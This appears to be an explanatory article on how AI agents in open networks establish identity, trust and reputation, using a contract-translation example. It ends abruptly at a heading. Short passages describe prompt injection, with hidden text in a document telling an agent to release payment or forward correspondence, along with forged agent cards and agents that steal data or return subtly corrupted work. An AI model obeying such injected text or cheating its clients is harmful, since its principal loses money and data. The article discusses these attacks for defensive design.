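# Trust, dialogue and influence among AI agents without a central authority

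## What makes trust hard when anyone's agents can join?

An AI agent is software that pursues goals on someone's behalf. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Additional software lets the model plan a step, carry it out with a tool, look at the result and plan again. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Agents that can affect one another's knowledge or actions form a multi-agent system. The system is open if any owner's agents can enter and leave it and no one controls admission or design. Words such as "trust" and "promise" describe patterns of behaviour when applied to agents, and do not imply that agents have an inner life.

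The problem is older than language models. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004), a survey of the field, described it in terms that still fit. Agents in an open system represent different parties, so a designer should expect each of them to pursue its own advantage. They can leave at any moment and return under another name. They differ in ability, and two of them may offer the same service at very different quality. They can also deal with each other under many different rules (auctions, negotiations, coalitions), and the choice of rules changes who gains. No agent has the full information about its counterparts that would let it calculate its best move, so it has to trust some of them.

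Trust is rarely a problem among agents run by one company. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify multi-agent systems by the weakest governance shared by any two of their agents. Where one organisation owns all the agents, it sets their objectives and permissions, and they can trust each other because their origin is known. Where several organisations share a platform, an agreement binds them and a third party can mediate. An open environment has no common owner, binding agreement or mediator, and Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it looks at first. The usual deterrents are also weak, because nobody can dismiss or sue an agent, and it may not exist next week. Most companies they consulted in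 2026 avoided open environments. The agents that did operate there were mainly personal ones such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run for themselves and that deals with whatever it meets on the web.

A system is open if anyone's agents can join, and decentralised if it works without a single body that all participants must trust to admit, rate or judge them. A marketplace that admits every agent is still centralised if its operator does all the rating. A register kept jointly by ten banks can be decentralised, with none of them in control, and still be closed to everyone else. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, argue for networks that are both open and decentralised, citing privacy, resilience and the absence of a single point of failure. The drawback is that no one has the authority to vouch for a stranger on everybody's behalf.

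### A translation job

Suppose a small furniture maker in Portugal needs a forty-page supply contract translated into Japanese by Friday, and nobody at the firm reads Japanese. The firm's agent has a budget and access to an open network where several dozen translation agents offer their services, but it has never dealt with any of them.

In Zhang and colleagues' design, the buyer's agent would first broadcast a short summary of the task. Agents that judge the task relevant to them would ask to connect. Each side would then check the other's identity and record, and the two would agree on the price, the division of responsibilities and the procedure before starting work.

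The buyer's agent depends on others at nearly every step. It relies on each candidate's description of itself and on witness reports, in which one agent tells another about its dealings with a third. It also relies on the translator's commitment to deliver by Friday. A commitment is a publicly checkable obligation that one agent takes on towards another. Finally, the buyer's agent relies on a translation it cannot fully check. It could use a model of its own to catch gross errors in the Japanese, but it would have little need of a translator if it could judge legal Japanese reliably.

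Older peer-to-peer networks had an easier task because someone who wanted a particular file could search for its known digital fingerprint, and the network only had to find who held it. A buyer has no such fingerprint to check a translation against. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), calls how easily a task's result can be checked its verifiability. A buyer can accept computer code or a mathematical proof from almost anyone, because a test or a proof checker can show whether it works. For work that is hard to verify, the buyer needs a supplier it already trusts or expensive oversight. The paper considers reversibility separately. Once the firm has signed the Japanese contract, finding the translation error does not undo the signing. The translation agent may also pass part of the job to another agent, which the buyer has no agreement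 with and cannot observe.

### Trust, reputation and influence

Trust is one agent's estimate that another will do as expected in a given task, together with its readiness to act on that estimate. Ramchurn and colleagues add the essential condition that the other party has "an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". Reputation is what others report or record about an agent's past conduct. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as a public history, whereas trust involves a private threshold that each delegating agent sets for the task, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall below that threshold.

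Whether a translator's record is good enough depends on what the buyer stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the buyer's estimate of the chance that the translation will be good, *G* the gain if it is and *L* the loss if it is not. Hiring the translator pays on average when *pG* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose a good translation is worth 400 euros to the firm and costs 100, so that *G* is 300. If the text is a brochure that the firm wants to read, a useless translation loses only the fee, so *L* is 100 and *p* has to exceed 25%. If it is the supply contract, and a mistranslated delivery clause would cost a further 9,900 euros, *L* is 10,000 and *p* has to exceed 97%. A translator with ninety good jobs out of a hundred should therefore get the brochure but not the contract.

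Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can arrive at *p*. It can learn from its own repeated dealings with the translator, perhaps starting with a few small jobs, ask others, or reason about the translator's motives, since an agent whose owner lives off repeat business has more to lose by cheating. They class all three as individual-level trust, which consists of one agent's beliefs about another. System-level trust comes from rules that make honesty each participant's best option, whatever its character. If the network holds the fee until the buyer has the finished text, a translator that delivers nothing earns nothing, so the buyer need not judge its honesty on that point. Ramchurn and colleagues regard the two levels as complementary, because rules cannot always secure good conduct without losing some efficiency, and agents must rely on their beliefs for whatever the rules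 don't cover.

One agent influences another when its messages or behaviour change what the other believes or does. If the translator writes that clause 14 is ambiguous in the Portuguese and proposes a clearer wording, and the buyer's agent adopts it, the translator has influenced the buyer's agent with good reasons. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving an agent or bypassing its judgement. A translator that invents a story about a rival leaking clients' files is manipulating the buyer's agent.

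Agents trust those with good reputations and give their messages more weight. Some of those messages are reports about other agents, which in turn affect those agents' reputations. If an agent is known for translating well, others may therefore believe what it reports about its competitors, although skill at translating is no evidence of honesty about them.

### What can go wrong

The translator may simply be incompetent. Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is right, and an agent may overstate its abilities without intending to deceive, because its model generated an overconfident description. A bad translation looks much the same to the buyer whether it came from poor ability or bad faith, so it is hard to know what to report afterwards.

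A hired agent can cheat in other ways besides keeping the fee and delivering nothing. Tomašev and colleagues list delegates that steal the data they receive for a task and delegates that return subtly corrupted work. Here, the translator could sell the furniture maker's prices to a competitor or alter a single clause. A client can also cheat, trying to push a competitor's agent out of the market by reporting a sound translation as a failure.

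False reviews become far more dangerous when one party can write all of them. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by running many identities, called Sybils, that appear to be independent. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. In the basic pattern described by Reid and colleagues, one agent registers identities A, B, C and D, and the first three report good dealings with D. When the furniture maker's agent looks up D, it finds what seem to be three satisfied customers. Three hundred fake identities would be even more convincing, and a genuine complaint would be easily lost among the praise. Any system that treats the number of reports as evidence is vulnerable to this attack, and theorists have proved that whole classes of reputation formula cannot withstand it.

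Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Ramchurn and colleagues described it in 2004 with the example of a seller that offers poor goods, leaves as soon as it has the money and then rejoins without penalty. A translation agent caught selling clients' prices could return under a new identity within minutes. Among parties who expect to meet again, the prospect of losing future business keeps many of them honest, but it does little to deter an agent that can drop its record. Honest newcomers also suffer, because a buyer cannot tell a translator with no history from one that has just discarded its history.

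Messages can also mislead the buyer's agent in a way no human buyer has to worry about. Language models take instructions as text, and they do not reliably separate the text they should obey from the text they should only process. A translated contract might contain an instruction, invisible on the printed page, to release the payment at once or forward the agent's correspondence. This is called prompt injection. It also makes reputation a less reliable guide, because an agent with a spotless record can act badly once a third party slips an instruction into its input. Zhang and colleagues point to a related weakness in classical reputation systems, which assume fairly stable participants even though an agent's owner can replace its code and keep its name.

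### What the communication protocols leave open

The technical standards that let agents work together across companies do not determine which agents can be trusted. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, lets agents advertise their skills, exchange messages and track shared tasks. The x402 protocol handles payment within the ordinary request and response between a program and a web server.

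With these three, the furniture maker's agent could find a translator, send it the contract and pay it, but would have no reason to believe the translation will be correct. Under A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of its identity and abilities. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls these cards "fundamentally self-claims". Existing web security doesn't solve the problem, because the certificates behind secure websites authenticate a domain but don't show how an agent will behave, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out. One attempt to provide that evidence is *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registers of agents' identities and track records on Ethereum, a public blockchain.

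### Six bases of trust

The buyer's agent could instead use one of the six bases for trust that Hu and Rong (2025) found when they compared that year's agent protocols in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*. They use "brief" for what most people would call a credential, which is a statement about an agent or its principal that an issuer has signed and others can check. "Stake" is money that an agent deposits and forfeits if it misbehaves.

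| Basis | What the buyer's agent goes by | In the translation job | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed, checkable credential | A translators' association certifies the agent for legal Japanese | The issuer may be careless, or the certificate out of date |
| Claim | The agent's own description | The Agent Card lists "contracts, Portuguese to Japanese" | Nobody has checked it |
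| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what happened | Secure hardware attests that the promised program processed the whole file | A program can run exactly as promised and translate badly |
| Stake | A deposit at risk | The translator puts up 500 euros, which it forfeits for serious errors | Someone has to detect the errors and rule on them |
| Reputation | Reports and records of past work | Forty earlier clients rate the agent | Reports can be false, and newcomers have none |
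| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The buyer blanks out names and prices, and opens the result where it can trigger no payments | It limits the damage without improving the translation |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would require proof and stake before any action that could do serious harm, use credentials for identity and first contact, and use reputation to help choose among candidates, but never in place of the other safeguards. The checks would also scale with the risk, so reading a public page would need little more than a claim, while a large payment would need several kinds of evidence at once. Their conclusions rest on a reasoned comparison of designs, without an experiment, and the approach suits some tasks better than others.

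The translation job is hard to check. Cryptography can establish which program ran, but no known proof can establish that a Japanese clause means the same as the Portuguese one. A deposit helps only if someone who reads both languages decides when the translator forfeits it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest panels of human experts or AI agents for such disputes, but the parties would then have to trust the panel. If everyone ends up using the same panel or certifying association, it becomes in effect a central authority. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* raises this objection to reputation systems, arguing that many of the ways to make them practical amount to setting up trusted authorities.

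Most of the six approaches also depend on reliable identities, which an open system does not supply by itself. Credentials, deposits and reviews attach to an identity, and they lose much of their value if the translator can discard that identity or if one reviewer can hold fifty. Constraint is the exception, since the buyer's agent can blank out the prices without knowing who will read the file. Hu and Rong treat a durable, checkable identity as a precondition for tracing and remedying misconduct, but they add that an agent with a verified identity may still be untrustworthy.

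## How can an agent prove who it is without a central registry?

An agent can prove, without anyone's permission, that it holds a particular secret. Decentralised identity is based on this ability. The agent's software picks a very large random number, the private key, and calculates a public key from it. No known method can feasibly calculate the private key from the public key. The agent publishes the public key and keeps the private key to itself. It can then sign a message by calculating a number from the message and the private key. Anyone can check that number against the public key.

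When the furniture maker's agent contacts a translation agent, it sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The translation agent signs the number and returns the signature. If the furniture maker's agent reused a number, an eavesdropper could replay the old signature.

The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a signature scheme that can be shown with small numbers. In this example, both sides divide every power, and every product of powers, by 23 and keep only the remainder. They leave exponents as they are. The translator's private key is *x* = 7, and its public key *y* is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. To sign, it picks a one-time secret *r* = 4 and calculates *t* = 2⁴ = 16. A hash function, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable number, turns *t*, *y* and the challenge into a number *c*, say 3. The translator returns *t* and *s* = *r* + *cx* = 25. The buyer's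 agent, which never sees the private key, calculates *c* for itself and checks that 2ˢ equals *t* × *yᶜ*. Both leave a remainder of 8, because 2 to the power *r* + *cx* equals 2ʳ times the *c*-th power of 2ˣ. Anyone could find a key this small by trial, but real private keys of this kind have about 76 digits.

Many agents today identify themselves with something weaker, usually an API key or bearer token, as Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* explains. This is a secret string that works like a password, so anyone who steals it can pose as the agent. In a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders by the software company Gravitee, 46% still authenticated agents with shared API keys. The security company DataDome found that roughly 80% of the sites it tested let false agent identities through. Both companies sell products in this area, so their figures are best read as rough indications.

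A correct signature shows that whoever answered the challenge controls the private key at that moment. If the same key passes again next month, the buyer's agent can link both jobs to that key and start to build a record, but it still doesn't know who is behind the key.

### From a key to a lasting identifier

A bare public key makes a poor long-term name, because an agent whose key leaks would have to start again under a new one and lose its record. A decentralised identifier (DID) separates the name from the key. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives the example did:example:123456789abcdefghi. The string starts with "did", then names the method for creating and looking up such identifiers, and ends with characters that the method assigns.

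Looking up the DID returns a short file, the DID document, which lists one or more public keys. The buyer's agent sends its challenge and uses a key from the document to check the signature on the reply. The DID's controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, can edit the document. If someone steals the translator's key, the controller can replace it and keep the DID, along with any reviews attached to it.

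Someone has to store the DID documents, however. The specification permits blockchains, peer-to-peer networks and "databases of any kind", so a DID can still depend on a single organisation's database. One common method, did:web, keeps the document on an ordinary website, so whoever controls the domain controls the identity. Before relying on a DID, the buyer's agent needs to know which method it uses and who could alter the document.

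A DID also gives no protection against Sybil attacks. Sporny and colleagues intend each party to hold as many DIDs as it wants, so that it can keep parts of its life separate. This helps privacy, but it also means that forty satisfied customers with forty valid DIDs may all be the same party. An agent can just as easily whitewash a bad reputation by switching to a new DID, which takes almost no effort to create.

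### Names that people can read

The buyer's agent can compare long strings of characters without error, but the firm's owner, who may have to approve the contract, will rely on a name such as "Tejo Legal Translation". In 2001 Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, a computer security specialist, proposed what is known as Zooko's triangle, the conjecture that a naming system can have at most two of three properties: readable names, security and decentralisation. A system is secure if its names lead to the right party even when someone tries to divert them.

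| Kind of name | Readable | Secure | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name with signed records | Yes | Yes | No, everyone relies on the same root servers |
| Public key, or a DID made from one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Name that each agent chooses for itself | Yes | No, two agents can choose the same one | Yes |

Random keys are so long that two agents will practically never generate the same one, so agents can create them without coordinating. But good readable names are scarce. If two agents call themselves Tejo Legal Translation, someone has to decide which one gets the name, and everyone else has to accept the decision.

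A blockchain can be used to assign names without an official in charge. Many computers jointly keep one register, and whoever claims a name on it first owns that name. The computer scientist Nick Szabo described the general approach in 1998, and the activist Aaron Swartz proposed a version modelled on Bitcoin in 2011. Namecoin and the Ethereum Name Service work this way, and many people regard such systems as refuting the conjecture. They do so only if attackers control a limited share of the computers or computing power behind the register. The register also establishes only who claimed a name first, so a fraudster who claims a translators' association's name before the association does will securely own it.

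Agents that already know each other can avoid the problem by keeping private address books. The furniture maker's agent could store a DID under "the translator we used in March". The nickname is readable and nobody else can change which DID it points to, but it means nothing to an agent that has not met the translator.

### Signed cards and credentials

Most buyers would first find the translator's name and skills in its A2A Agent Card. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists the required fields, which include a name, a description, a version, network addresses and skills. Signatures are optional. The buyer's agent reads the card before it has any reason to trust the translator, so a forged card could do real harm. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, describes how an attacker could use one to send the buyer's requests to another computer,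 remove a login requirement or claim abilities the translator doesn't have.

To sign a card, the translator's software puts the fields into a standard order and removes unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs the result. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to version 1.0 of A2A, the buyer's software repeats the preparation, fetches the public key that the signature refers to and checks that the signature matches the card. The check fails if even one letter of the card has changed.

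An attacker can still replace the whole card, sign the replacement with its own key and point the buyer's software to that key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the software company API7, therefore recommends that the buyer have a policy on which signers to accept, where to get their keys and how to handle revoked keys. Checking signatures gives little protection if the buyer also accepts unsigned cards, because the attacker can leave the signature off. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the card is accurate, because the card is the translator's description of itself.

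A verifiable credential adds a signed statement from a third party. Suppose a translators' association has tested a translation agent and signs a statement, valid until the end of 2027, that the holder of a certain DID is competent in legal Japanese. The buyer's agent checks the association's signature, the expiry date and whether the association has withdrawn the statement. It also sends the translator a fresh challenge to prove that it controls the DID, because otherwise anyone who had copied the credential could present it. If everything passes, the buyer's agent knows that the association issued this statement about whoever controls the DID. How far it can rely on the statement depends on how the association tests.

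Credentials can also reveal less than a paper certificate would. According to Biometric Update, the buyer's agent could prove that it has enough authority to pay the translator's price without disclosing its limit, which a seller could use in a negotiation. The same article reports that researchers at Technische Universität Berlin built a prototype in which agents used DIDs and credentials to establish trust across organisations. The credentials recorded each agent's role, abilities and permissions. The prototype shows that DIDs and credentials can work together, but it is a limited test of trust because a laboratory system includes few strangers with a reason to cheat.

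### Who is the agent acting for?

An agent that claims to represent a Portuguese furniture maker has ordered forty pages of work, and the translator needs to know whether the firm will pay. The firm assures the translator with a delegation credential, a statement signed with the firm's own key that the agent with a given DID may buy translation services on its behalf, for up to 100 euros, until Friday. The translator checks the firm's signature and challenges the agent to show that it holds the key for that DID.

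Indicio, a company that sells decentralised identity software, proposes to bind each authorisation to one amount, one counterparty and one transaction, so that nobody can use it twice. The agent's language model would run in the cloud, while the firm's key stayed on a device in the office. If a hidden instruction in a document led the agent to request a payment of 5,000 euros, the device would not sign it. The device would not stop the agent from spending the permitted 100 euros on the wrong translator. According to Biometric Update, Indicio has demonstrated an agent checking a human's credential, but delegation and mutual checks between agents are still planned.

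The limits need to separate different kinds of permission, so that an agent allowed to read a tax record is not automatically allowed to file a return. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project on agents that deal with public services, distinguishes between reading information, carrying out an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature.

Delegation becomes harder to control when it continues down a chain. The translator might hire another agent to check the legal terminology, and that agent might hire a third. Each should receive no more authority than the agent that hired it has. *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual proposal and not an adopted internet standard, warns that an agent whose certificate lets it issue certificates to others can create as many subordinates as it likes without applying to the registry that is supposed to check them.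 Ordinary verification finds nothing wrong, because every signature in the chain is valid. The draft therefore forbids certificates that let agents issue others, and says that even a compliant certificate only establishes identity and gives no authority to act.

### Copies, new models and sold identities

A passport connects a document to a body, and a person has only one body. An agent consists of files, so its owner can copy the model, the instructions and the private key to a hundred computers, and each copy will answer the challenge correctly. This may not harm the furniture maker, since a translation agency with many staff also works under one name. But it matters if one copy receives a confidential contract and the buyer assumes that no other copy can read it, or if a thief holds one of the copies. Keeping the private key in a chip that never releases it makes theft harder, but many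 programs can still send requests to the same chip.

The owner can also replace the model without changing the key. The translator with forty good reviews may have earned them with an expensive model and now run a cheap one. The buyer can't see this through A2A, because it lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle "opaque execution". A credential could name the exact version that the association tested, but it would then expire with every update, and agents are updated far more often than associations hold examinations.

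One answer is to give each person a single machine identity that stays the same however often their agents' software changes. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, favours this approach in his essay on Estonia's plans (Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*). So does the entrepreneur Taavi Kotka, whom he cites as observing that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on any given day. A single identity makes it clear who is responsible for an agent's actions. It is less useful to a buyer who wants to predict quality, because the reviews may still describe a model that no longer runs.

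An owner can also sell the whole identity by handing over the private key. Whoever buys the key can pass every challenge and inherits the record, and nobody else has to know about the sale. Under the proposed Ethereum standard ERC-8004, identities are tokens, so owners can transfer them in an ordinary transaction. A legitimate business may have good reasons to sell its identity, but a translator that plans to retire also has reason to sell, and a fraudster may pay well for forty good reviews to exploit once. A credential that names the legal owner helps if the customer's agent checks it again before each large job and the issuer withdraws it after a sale, but these steps don't prevent an owner from secretly renting out the key.

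Continued use of the same key is therefore good evidence of continued access to it, but much weaker evidence that the same software or owner is behind the key.

### Who vouches for the issuers?

The furniture maker's agent has no record of the translators' association. A fraudster could invent an association, generate a key pair for it and certify a thousand translation agents in an afternoon, and all the signatures would be valid. The furniture maker's agent could look for a credential for the association, perhaps from a ministry, but it would then need a reason to trust the ministry's key.

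In practice the chain ends at a list of accepted issuers. Indicio proposes trust lists, which are files that tell agents which issuers to accept for a given purpose. Web browsers have worked this way for decades, with built-in lists of the authorities whose certificates they accept. Whoever maintains a popular list in effect decides which issuers are accepted. Regulators can have a similar effect. Biometric Update reports that on 8 September 2026 the US financial crime agency FinCEN and four other regulators permitted banks to accept verifiable credentials when checking customers' identities. This gives an advantage to issuers that banks recognise.

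So credentials do reintroduce authorities, but there can be more than one. The furniture maker could accept the lists of issuers kept by its bank and a Portuguese trade body, while the translator relies on a Japanese list. No issuer would have a veto over the whole network. But two strangers' lists may have no issuer in common, in which case they still can't use credentials to prove who they are to each other.

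### National registries or open identifiers

The open standards are still unfinished. DIDs became an official web standard on 19 July 2022 (W3C, 2022). Version 1.1 became a Candidate Recommendation on 5 March 2026, the stage at which W3C asks developers to test a specification in working software. Version 1.1 cannot become a full standard until the companion specification for looking up DIDs has met the requirements of the same stage. That companion, *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v0.3* (Sabadello and Zagidulin, 2026), was still a Working Draft on 13 April.

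Use is uneven too. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) compared public figures on software downloads and activity as of 19 November 2026 and judged identity and delegation the least settled parts of agent technology. The most downloaded identity project was Web Bot Auth, from the internet company Cloudflare, which lets a website identify the agent making a request. It uses neither decentralized identifiers (DIDs) nor verifiable credentials, and it does not establish whom the agent acts for. Edwards runs two identity companies, so he has an interest in the gap he describes.

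China's government cites the lack of international agreement as a reason for having its own system. On 26 June 2026 it announced seven national standards for connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. Under the procedure described in *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, 2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that by July the authorities had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries.

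Estonia's plan for identifying AI agents builds on the way people already delegate rights to each other. Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed "AI ID codes" on 17 June 2026, and the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) gives examples of limits a code could set, such as only viewing data or spending up to a fixed sum. At present, an agent has to use its user's entire digital identity, according to Bug.hr's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*. An Estonian accountant can already file a client's taxes under the accountant's own identity, using rights the client has granted, and Ilves would extend this arrangement to software. In his design, which he presents as a personal view, the machine identity would have a number from a separate series and remain tied to its owner. Michal gave no starting date and did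 not explain who would be liable for an agent's mistakes.

One argument for registries is that, after a bad translation, they can lead the furniture maker to a company with an address, which it can sue, whereas a DID leads it to a key. A registry can also suspend an agent for everyone at once. The Estonian Information System Authority warns that public services could otherwise come to depend on foreign companies' proprietary systems.

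Sporny and colleagues object that outside authorities decide what ordinary identifiers refer to and when to revoke them, and that such identifiers can reveal personal information or stop working if the organisation that issued them closes. An authority that can suspend fraudsters can also suspend competitors, critics or foreigners. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that no single company should vouch for the parties to every transaction. His alternative still requires each action to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority, which is also the main purpose of the registries.

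The two approaches can work together. Sporny and colleagues allow DIDs that build on centrally registered identifiers, and a state registry could issue credentials that agents attach to their own DIDs. The translator could then show its Estonian registration to a buyer who wants to be able to sue, and withhold it from one who only wants a brochure translated. There is still disagreement over whether agents should have to register to take part, a rule that would mean the network was no longer open. China's standards are guidance for now, but SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* a plan to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. SESEC warns that foreign agents might then need a Chinese code to operate in China.

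Registration alone does not stop Sybil attacks either. China's standard gives each agent one code, which does not limit how many agents a company may register. The provider might notice that fifty agents have the same owner, but a buyer who sees fifty valid codes learns this only if the registry discloses it. Ilves's single machine identity per person would limit how many identities an individual could hold, because it relies on a state register of people. He leaves open whether companies would also get one. If they did, a fraudster could get several by founding several companies.

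## How can an agent judge a stranger from experience and from what others say?

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has hired one translation agent four times, for brochures and letters, and three of the translations were good. The translator now offers to translate the next supply contract. To decide, the furniture maker's agent needs an estimate of *p*, the chance that the job will go well. On the figures used earlier, *p* has to exceed 25% for a brochure and 97% for the contract. The translator's raw success rate is 75%, but a raw rate is a poor guide after only a few jobs, since it would have been 100% after a single good one.

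### Counting good and bad outcomes

A standard way to allow for thin evidence comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. Before any dealings, the buyer's agent treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true value is *p*, the chance of seeing *r* good jobs and *s* bad ones in a particular order is *pʳ*(1 − *p*)*ˢ*. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now weight each possible value of *p* by that quantity. Its estimate is the weighted average:

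∫ *pʳ⁺¹*(1 − *p*)*ˢ* d*p* ÷ ∫ *pʳ*(1 − *p*)*ˢ* d*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. They simplify because the integral of *pᵃ*(1 − *p*)*ᵇ* over that range is *a*!*b*!/(*a* + *b* + 1)!, and almost all the factors cancel. The weights form a beta distribution, which gives the method its name. In effect, the agent adds one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job to the record.

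Three good jobs and one bad one give 4/6, or 0.67, which is more than enough for a brochure but far too low for the contract. The translator would need 33 good jobs without a failure to get past 97%, or 66 good jobs if it had failed once.

Old results may no longer describe the translator, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor. Each time a new result comes in, the agent first multiplies the old counts by a number such as 0.9. A smaller factor lets the agent notice a change sooner, but it also limits how sure the agent can become of anyone. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless run of good jobs never counts as more than ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so the estimate never rises above 11/12, or about 0.92, and no translator could qualify for the contract.

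### Adding what others say

Suppose forty other agents each report one good job by the same translator. If the buyer's agent counts these reports like its own experience, it has 43 good jobs and one bad one, and the estimate rises to 44/46, or 0.96. If it counts each report as a tenth of a job, the reports add only four good jobs and the estimate is 8/10, or 0.80. The estimate depends far more on the discount than on the buyer's own four jobs.

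Jøsang and Ismail discount a witness's report according to the witness's own reputation with the buyer. If the buyer has had *R* good and *S* bad dealings with a witness, and the witness reports *r* good jobs and *s* bad ones, the good jobs count as 2*Rr* / ((*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*). For example, if the buyer has had eight good dealings and no bad ones with a witness that reports forty good jobs and no bad ones, the forty jobs count as 6.4. However many good jobs that witness reported, they would never count as more than eight. This is a strong defence against invented praise, but it also discards every report, including honest ones, from agents the buyer has never dealt with.

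The formula also assumes that agents that do good work give good testimony. Klos and La Poutré (2004), in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, use the same beta estimate without a central record. They leave out this discount because they regard reliability at a task and reliability as a witness as separate.

The model in *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) judges witnesses by their testimony instead. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes how it works. The buyer's agent starts with the beta estimate from its own experience and calculates how confident it can be in that estimate. After three good jobs and one bad one, for example, the estimate is 0.67, but there is only a 39% chance that the translator's true reliability lies within 0.1 of it.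 If the agent's confidence is below a minimum it has set, the agent asks witnesses how many good and bad jobs they have had from the translator.

When the agent later hires a translator that a witness reported on, it compares the report with the results. From these comparisons it calculates the probability that the witness's reports are right within a reasonable margin, and uses it to weight the witness's later reports. Suppose a witness rates some translators as 90% reliable. The witness's later reports will gain weight if about nine in ten of those translators' jobs for the furniture maker turn out well, but will count for very little if half the jobs fail. The weight of one tenth in the example would roughly suit a witness whose reports have a 10% chance of being about right.

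This takes time, because the buyer has to hire the same agents that the witness reported on. A witness can also tell the truth about unimportant agents for months and then lie once about an important one. A quicker method is to discard reports that differ sharply from the rest, but this works only when a large majority of the reports are fair. If forty friends of the translator falsely praised it, the buyer would discard the one honest complaint.

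### Combining four kinds of evidence

Huynh and colleagues built their own model, FIRE, for cases in which one kind of evidence is missing. It combines four.

| Evidence | What the buyer's agent uses | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | Its own ratings of the translator | 2.0 |
| Roles | Rules from its owner, such as "trust our own company's agents" | 2.0 |
| Witness reports | Ratings that it collects from other agents | 1.0 |
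| References | Signed ratings that the translator hands over | 0.5 |

To find witnesses, the agent asks two acquaintances that are likely to know the translator. Each either supplies its ratings or names two more agents to ask, and the search stops after five steps. References require no search, because the translator collects a signed rating after each job and shows it to prospective clients. The signature stops the translator from altering a rating, but the translator can still hide bad ones. Huynh and colleagues give references the lowest weight because they expect agents to show only their best ones.

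For each kind of evidence, the agent averages the ratings, giving recent ones more weight, to get a trust value between −1 and 1. In the experiments, a rating lost half its weight every five rounds. Each value also has a reliability between 0 and 1, which is lower when the ratings disagree. One fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, and two fresh ratings that agree give 0.75. The agent then combines the values in a weighted average, where each value's weight is its default weight multiplied by its reliability.

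Suppose the buyer has one fresh rating of its own, a lukewarm 0.2, with a reliability of 0.5. Witnesses give 0.8 and the translator's references give 1.0, each with a reliability of 0.9, and no role applies. The weights are then 1.0, 0.9 and 0.45, and the overall trust value is (0.2 + 0.72 + 0.45) / 2.35, or 0.58. A plain average of the three values would be 0.67.

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of a single service. Ten were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each interaction gave the consumer between −10 and 10 points. The simulation placed the agents on a sphere, and a provider's service became worse for consumers beyond a certain distance, so two honest consumers could rate the same provider differently. One group of 500 consumers used FIRE, another chose providers at random, and a third used SPORAS, an earlier system that collects everybody's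 ratings on a central server.

On their first interaction, SPORAS users averaged 0.20 points and FIRE users −0.16. FIRE users led by 5.06 to 3.53 on the fifth interaction and by 5.53 to 3.62 on the tenth. After the first ten rounds, a typical FIRE estimate drew on only about three ratings, compared with about sixteen for SPORAS. Huynh and colleagues attribute FIRE's lead to the extra weight it gives to direct experience, which reflects the consumer's own location. A decentralised method can therefore do better than a central one where agents' circumstances differ.

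References were surprisingly valuable. Consumers that used all the available evidence reached a stable level of about 6 points within eight interactions. Without references, they reached only 2.57 points after ten. Consumers relying on direct experience alone needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and still did worse than users of references did after five.

These results hold only for agents that tell the truth. Every witness and referee in the simulation reported its real rating. Huynh and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for an open system and leave relaxing it to later work. References benefited most from this assumption. In a real market, a translator could swap glowing references with three friends, and a buyer with no other evidence would have little to check them against.

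### Passing trust along a network

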